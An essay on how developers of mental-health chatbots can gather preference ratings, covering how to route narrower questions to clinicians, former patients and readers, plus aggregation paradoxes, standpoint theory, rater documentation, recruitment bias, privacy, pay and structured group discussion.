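Even if a developer scores replies separately for clinicians and users, both groups are judging which reply is better overall. A psychiatrist then has to guess how a reply would feel to someone who has been numb for a year, and a former patient has to guess at the dangers of stopping a drug suddenly. The developer could instead split the overall preference into narrower questions and send each to the people best placed to answer it. Clinicians would check drug interactions, people who have been in the situation would say whether a reply feels dismissive, and the intended readers would show whether they understand it. This would put into practice Fréel and colleagues' idea that authority should move to whoever knows most about a question.

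Researchers often already split preferences into criteria, but they tend to have the same people judge all of them. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), six licensed clinicians compared pairs of replies on seven criteria, including safety, empathy and patient autonomy. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three people with psychiatric training scored how accurately replies reflected the user's emotional experience. They may be good at this, but only people who have had such experiences could confirm it. Wang and colleagues point out that few evaluations include both users and therapists.

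Giving each group fewer questions also lightens the work. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) left clarity off the psychiatrists' form to avoid overwhelming them. It measured readability with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which is based only on the length of words and sentences. "Taper" scores as easy because it is short, but many patients may not know how to taper a drug. Patients could have rated clarity instead of the psychiatrists.

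### The antidepressant replies, question by question

Response A comforts the user and sides with them against their sister. Response B warns of withdrawal and suggests calling the prescriber. Response C does the same and adds that numbness is a known side effect worth raising. To compare them, the developer lists questions about what could make one reply better than another, then decides which raters should answer each. The percentages below are invented and show the share of raters who answer "yes".

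| Question | Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the advice about the drug safe? | Clinicians | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Would this have felt dismissive to you? | People whose antidepressant made them numb | 45% | 70% | 25% |
| Can the reader say what to do next? | People taking an antidepressant | 15% | 90% | 80% |
| Is it fair to the sister? | General public | 30% | 85% | 85% |

For the third question, the readers would say what they would do next and a researcher would check their answers, because people can find a reply clear and still misunderstand it.

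The developer then has to combine the answers. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) notes that healthcare evaluations benefit from applying a safety threshold first and ranking only the acceptable replies. Here, the threshold rules out Response A. Response C is 45 points better than B on dismissiveness and 10 points worse on clarity, so it ranks higher unless clarity is weighted more than 4.5 times as heavily as dismissiveness. Unlike a single overall preference, the separate answers also suggest how to improve C, which probably needs shorter sentences.

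The list of questions may leave out something important, so each group should also choose an overall favourite for a sample of pairs. If former patients keep choosing B over C even though they find B more dismissive, they care about something that isn't on the list. Raters also need space for comments. Otherwise, a clinician who dislikes how Response A flatters the user might mark it as unsafe because the form offers no other way to object.

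### When an answer falls under two remits

Clinicians may insist that a reply tell the user to call their prescriber, while a former patient whose doctor ignored their numbness may read that advice as a brush-off. The developer can often separate the reply's content from its wording. Clinicians decide that the reply must recommend the call, former patients choose the wording they find least dismissive, and clinicians check that the reworded reply still gives the same advice.

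Deciding which raters should judge a question is harder when the dispute is about what a reply should say first. For example, clinicians might decide whether the best reply opens with the withdrawal warning, while former patients decide whether that opening would make the reply feel dismissive.

| | The best reply opens with the warning | If it does, it will feel dismissive | The best reply will feel dismissive |
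|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | **True** | False | False |
| Former patients | False | **True** | False |

The bold answers are the ones each group has the right to decide. Together they imply that the best reply will feel dismissive, a conclusion everyone rejects, even though each group's own answers are consistent.

The example adapts one by Dietrich and List (2008), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, about a committee of climate experts. They prove more generally that if two groups each have the final say on a question, and the questions are logically linked, no method of combining their judgments can always respect both groups' decisions, accept whatever everyone agrees on and avoid contradictions. The link can be indirect, through other questions that the groups also judge.

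The developer can avoid the contradiction by giving the groups questions that aren't linked, such as whether the dose is correct and whether the greeting is friendly. But many questions about a reply are linked because they concern the same few sentences. The contradiction also disappears if one group accepts the other's answer. For example, if the clinicians believe the former patients about the opening, they must either drop the demand for an early warning or accept that the best reply will feel dismissive.

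Dietrich and List also discuss rights that other considerations can override. For the antidepressant message, clinicians could require a warning somewhere in the reply and former patients could decide where it goes, except when the user mentions suicidal thoughts. If a group has the final say because of its knowledge, the best rule is the one that produces the most correct answers. If it has the final say because the decision affects its members, the developer also has to decide how to weigh that claim against other values.

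### The case for lived experience

The philosophical case for lived experience draws on standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It holds that what people know depends partly on their position in society, and that people with less power often notice things that those in charge can safely ignore. For example, a patient on a psychiatric ward learns how staff talk to patients when the consultant has left. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) cite the philosopher Sandra Harding's description of knowledge as rooted in "a situated, embodied, location in the world" and argue that experience can produce insights that formal training may not.

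Standpoint theory doesn't imply that patients are always right. Many of its supporters think people have to work to develop a standpoint, by comparing their experiences with those of others in the same position. The theory also applies to psychiatrists, who see illness from their own particular position.

In England, the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care, includes "experts by experience", people who have recently used services, in some of its inspections. They talk to patients and relatives and report what they hear to the inspectors. Their own history may help them ask better questions and put people at ease, but they gather other people's accounts instead of treating their own as typical. A developer could likewise employ a former patient both to rate a chatbot's replies and to interview other patients about them.

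The Chicago residents recognised gang signs and rappers who had been murdered. This is good evidence for the theory because others could check what the residents saw once they had explained it. A former patient's report that a reply feels cold is harder to check, but it is more convincing if other former patients react the same way.

Preferences are weaker evidence when people judge advice about a problem they haven't solved, as the autistic workers did with GPT-4's advice. People who have already come off an antidepressant may therefore be better judges of advice about stopping than people who are about to try.

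### The case for professional authority

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which sets out the plan for the VERA-MH suicide-safety test, calls for experienced clinicians at every stage of design and validation. The argument for using them is that they have training, have seen many patients rather than one, and must answer for their mistakes. They also see delayed harm. A user who stops an antidepressant and feels more alive a week later might rate Response A highly, while a psychiatrist may remember patients who felt the same and relapsed after three months. The paper adds that replies that look harmless individually can add up to a dangerous conversation.

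Experts' training is the strongest argument for using them as raters when a question has a factual answer. Training helps less when clinicians have to rank safety, warmth and respect for the user's culture. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, for example, disagreed about what good care is.

Seeing many patients helps a clinician recognise rare problems, but the patients aren't a random sample. Suppose 100 people start seeing a psychiatrist at a clinic each month. Ninety of them leave after three months, and ten stay for three years. At any time, the clinic will have about 270 short-term and 360 long-term patients. Long-term patients make up 10% of those who start treatment but 57% of current patients, so the psychiatrists could easily overestimate how often people stay ill. They could also overestimate how often a drug causes delayed harm, because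 people who stopped it without trouble have little reason to come back and say so.

Clinicians' professional accountability doesn't automatically extend to their ratings. A psychiatrist can face a complaint or lose their licence for giving a patient dangerous advice, but if they rate a dangerous chatbot reply 5 out of 5, they will probably never learn what happened to the users who read it. A developer who wants accountable ratings could ask clinicians to explain their safety decisions and have colleagues review them.

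Careful selection can make professional judgments more reliable, and *SAFE-Teen* is a thorough example. The team advertised for clinicians who had treated adolescents and received over 100 applications. It interviewed 19 applicants and chose seven after a paid trial in which they wrote scenarios and reviewed one another's work. Five more clinicians joined through earlier collaborations. Researchers usually select people with lived experience through a few screening questions, but they could use similar trials, for example to find people who can explain their reactions clearly.

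### Who gets to be an expert

Researchers often don't explain why they consider someone an expert. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 papers about machine-learning systems that referred to experts or non-experts. Of these, 51 did not explicitly define either term. For 29 papers, Díaz and Smith could not infer an obvious definition from the rest of the text. Another paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

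Forty-two papers in the review defined expertise by education, certification or profession. Some also counted years of work, but the review doesn't list lived experience as a basis for expertise. The review searched only paper titles, so it could have missed studies that recruited patients or community members without calling them experts. It is still good evidence of whom researchers mean by "experts".

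Díaz and Smith also found that researchers mostly used experts as sources of data or facts. They counted only four cases in which experts helped decide what a system should predict and how people should use it. This matters for splitting up preferences, because whoever writes the questions decides what raters can object to. If psychiatrists write the whole form, it may not ask about numbness.

*MindBench.ai*, a website for comparing language models and mental-health chatbots, gives people with lived experience some influence at this earlier stage. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025) developed it in partnership with the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a large American organisation for people with mental illness and their families. The site has profiles covering matters such as privacy and data storage, and benchmarks that test how well each system handles clinical situations.

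To write the profile questions, three raters reviewed the 105 questions in the team's older database of mental-health apps. They discussed disagreements until they agreed, then asked for feedback from a patient advisory board, the database's users and people at public webinars. The final list kept 48 of the old questions and added 59 new ones about language models. Patients could therefore comment on what the site should tell people, although the paper doesn't report which questions changed as a result.

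People with lived experience play a smaller part in the benchmark scores, which rely on expert ratings. In one test item, a client says their thoughts are too terrible to tell anyone. One helper replies that they are a trained professional and can be objective. The other says that the client seems to imagine people would be shocked by such thoughts. Experts gave the first reply an average score of −2.14 and the second +2.14. People who have had such thoughts could also judge these replies, which differ mainly in how they would make the client feel. The team also wrote 75 new clinical cases with psychiatry residents, which experts are validating too.

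Dwyer and colleagues point out that the ratings behind the site's rankings can also be turned into preference pairs for training chatbots. They invite experts "by training or lived experience" to contribute benchmarks, and hope to work with NAMI on measuring how chatbots affect patients over time. If NAMI members rated the replies too, developers could compare the members' preferences with the clinicians'.

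Other projects have involved people with lived experience at a later stage. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, they were among those who commented on VERA-MH during a months-long public consultation, after the team had released a first version. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. People who comment on a draft can correct its mistakes, but those who help write the first version can also change what it measures.

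### Documenting the raters

*CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz and colleagues, lists questions for people who create datasets about the instructions, the choice of raters, working conditions, the handling of disagreement and the release of the data. The table applies some of these questions to an invented panel of former patients.

| What to document | Example for the antidepressant panel |
|---|---|
| Perspective sought | People whose antidepressant made them numb in the past five years |
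| Recruitment | Half through clinics, half through a general survey website |
| People excluded | Anyone currently in a mental-health crisis |
| Exact question | "Would this reply have felt dismissive to you at the time?" |
| Risks explained beforehand | Some messages mention suicide; raters can skip any of them |
| Pay and contact | Hourly rate, including for skipped items; a named person to write to |
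| Final labels | Share who answered "yes", with individual answers kept |
| Later changes | How raters can withdraw their data |

Documentation also makes questionable choices visible. In a hypothetical example from Díaz and colleagues, the developers want raters who have been harassed online, and they reject anyone who doesn't label certain tweets as toxic. The developers chose those tweets because they all agreed about them. This test may keep out people who enjoy abuse, but it also makes the remaining raters more likely to share the developers' views. Someone who later uses the dataset needs to know about both the recruitment criterion and the test.

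### Recruitment, privacy and burden

One former patient can't speak for all of them, and neither can fifty if they come from the same place. Members of a support group may have met because they had similar problems, and they may have come to see them in similar ways. If a panel of $n$ people comes from groups of $m$ members each, and the correlation between the opinions of two members of the same group is $\rho$, the panel is worth about

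$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independently chosen people. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty members of one support group are worth only eight or nine, while ten members from each of five groups are worth about 26. Patient organisations are the easiest place to find raters, so developers should recruit from several of them and also look for people who belong to none.

Recruitment also favours people who are well. Someone in the middle of withdrawal is unlikely to rate two hundred replies. Suppose 30% of people who have recovered and 70% of people who are still ill would find a reply dismissive. If the two groups are the same size but 90% of the panel has recovered, 34% of the panel would find the reply dismissive, compared with 50% of the two groups overall. Shorter sessions or phone interviews might bring in more people who are ill. Crowd-work websites may already reach some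 of them, since Díaz and colleagues report that many people do this work because illness or disability prevents them from working outside their home.

To qualify, lived-experience raters may have to disclose a diagnosis or a history of abuse, whereas a psychiatrist can give a licence number. Díaz and colleagues warn that publishing personal details with a dataset can make raters identifiable. Removing names may not be enough if only one person in the data is a 60-year-old man in a small town who has taken a particular drug. A separate recruiter could check who qualifies and give the developer only an ID number for each rater. Other researchers could then study how individual raters differ, but not whether age or diagnosis explains those differences.

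Inclusion can harm the people it is meant to help. Díaz and colleagues discuss "predatory inclusion", in which a project includes a marginalised group in ways that exploit it. For example, a company might use disabled people's ratings to advertise a chatbot as inclusive without fixing the replies the raters objected to.

Reading abuse about yourself is also different from reading abuse about someone else. In the hypothetical harassment example, the texts could remind raters of past trauma, and the developers warn them about this before they start. Real crowd workers often have less protection. Some have had to sign agreements that prevented them from discussing disturbing material with anyone, even to get support.

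Pay and insecurity can affect the ratings too. Díaz and colleagues cite surveys that put median earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work website, at roughly $2 an hour, while the clinicians in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* received $300. In another survey, 94% of crowd workers said they had done work that was rejected or unpaid. Workers also tend to guess what the task's creator wants. A former patient who fears losing the payment may therefore give the expected answer instead of an honest reaction.

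A developer can reduce the burden by having both groups rate a random sample first. If a sample of 200 out of 5,000 replies shows that former patients and clinicians disagree mainly about referrals, former patients could then concentrate on replies that contain a referral. The developer should still send them a few other replies at random, because a small sample will miss rare problems.

### Letting the groups talk

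A developer could bring the groups together to discuss the replies, rather than only sending them separate questions. A former patient might explain that they had already called their prescriber twice and been told to wait, and a psychiatrist that sudden irritability is common after stopping the drug. Each could then reconsider the replies with information they had lacked.

Díaz and Smith suggest that focus groups and other joint activities might draw out knowledge that people can't easily express alone. In one project they describe, researchers and physicians developed labels for clinical notes over several rounds, which let the physicians influence what the labels captured. The Chicago residents who reviewed disputed tweets with researchers also revealed knowledge that their labels did not show. These examples show that discussion can uncover raters' reasons, but they don't show that it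 produces better ratings.

There is little evidence about how discussion affects the ratings themselves. In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists discussed the scales for 90 minutes and still agreed poorly, although they might have agreed even less without the discussion. In Chandra and colleagues' study, annotators settled every disputed label by talking, but full agreement doesn't show that the labels became more accurate. No experiment seems to have had clinicians and people with a condition rate chatbot replies, discuss them together and rate them again.

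Discussion can also hide disagreement. A former patient may give way to a psychiatrist because of the psychiatrist's status or confidence. A careful procedure would therefore keep a record of what people thought before they talked:

1. Everyone rates the replies alone and writes down a reason.
2. The groups discuss only the replies they disagree about, and a moderator makes sure that former patients speak first on questions about their own reactions.
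3. Everyone rates the replies again in private.
4. The developer keeps both sets of ratings, along with the reasons people gave for changing their minds.

Researchers could test the effect of discussion by randomly choosing half of the disputed replies for raters to discuss and having raters score the other half twice without discussion. On questions with a known answer, such as whether a drug can cause withdrawal symptoms, they could check whether discussion leads more raters to the right answer. On whether a reply is dismissive, clinicians could predict how a new group of former patients would react, and discussion should make those predictions more accurate. If the former patients who joined the discussion call fewer replies dismissive afterward but the new group still objects to those replies, the discussion has probably taught the participants to defer to the clinicians.
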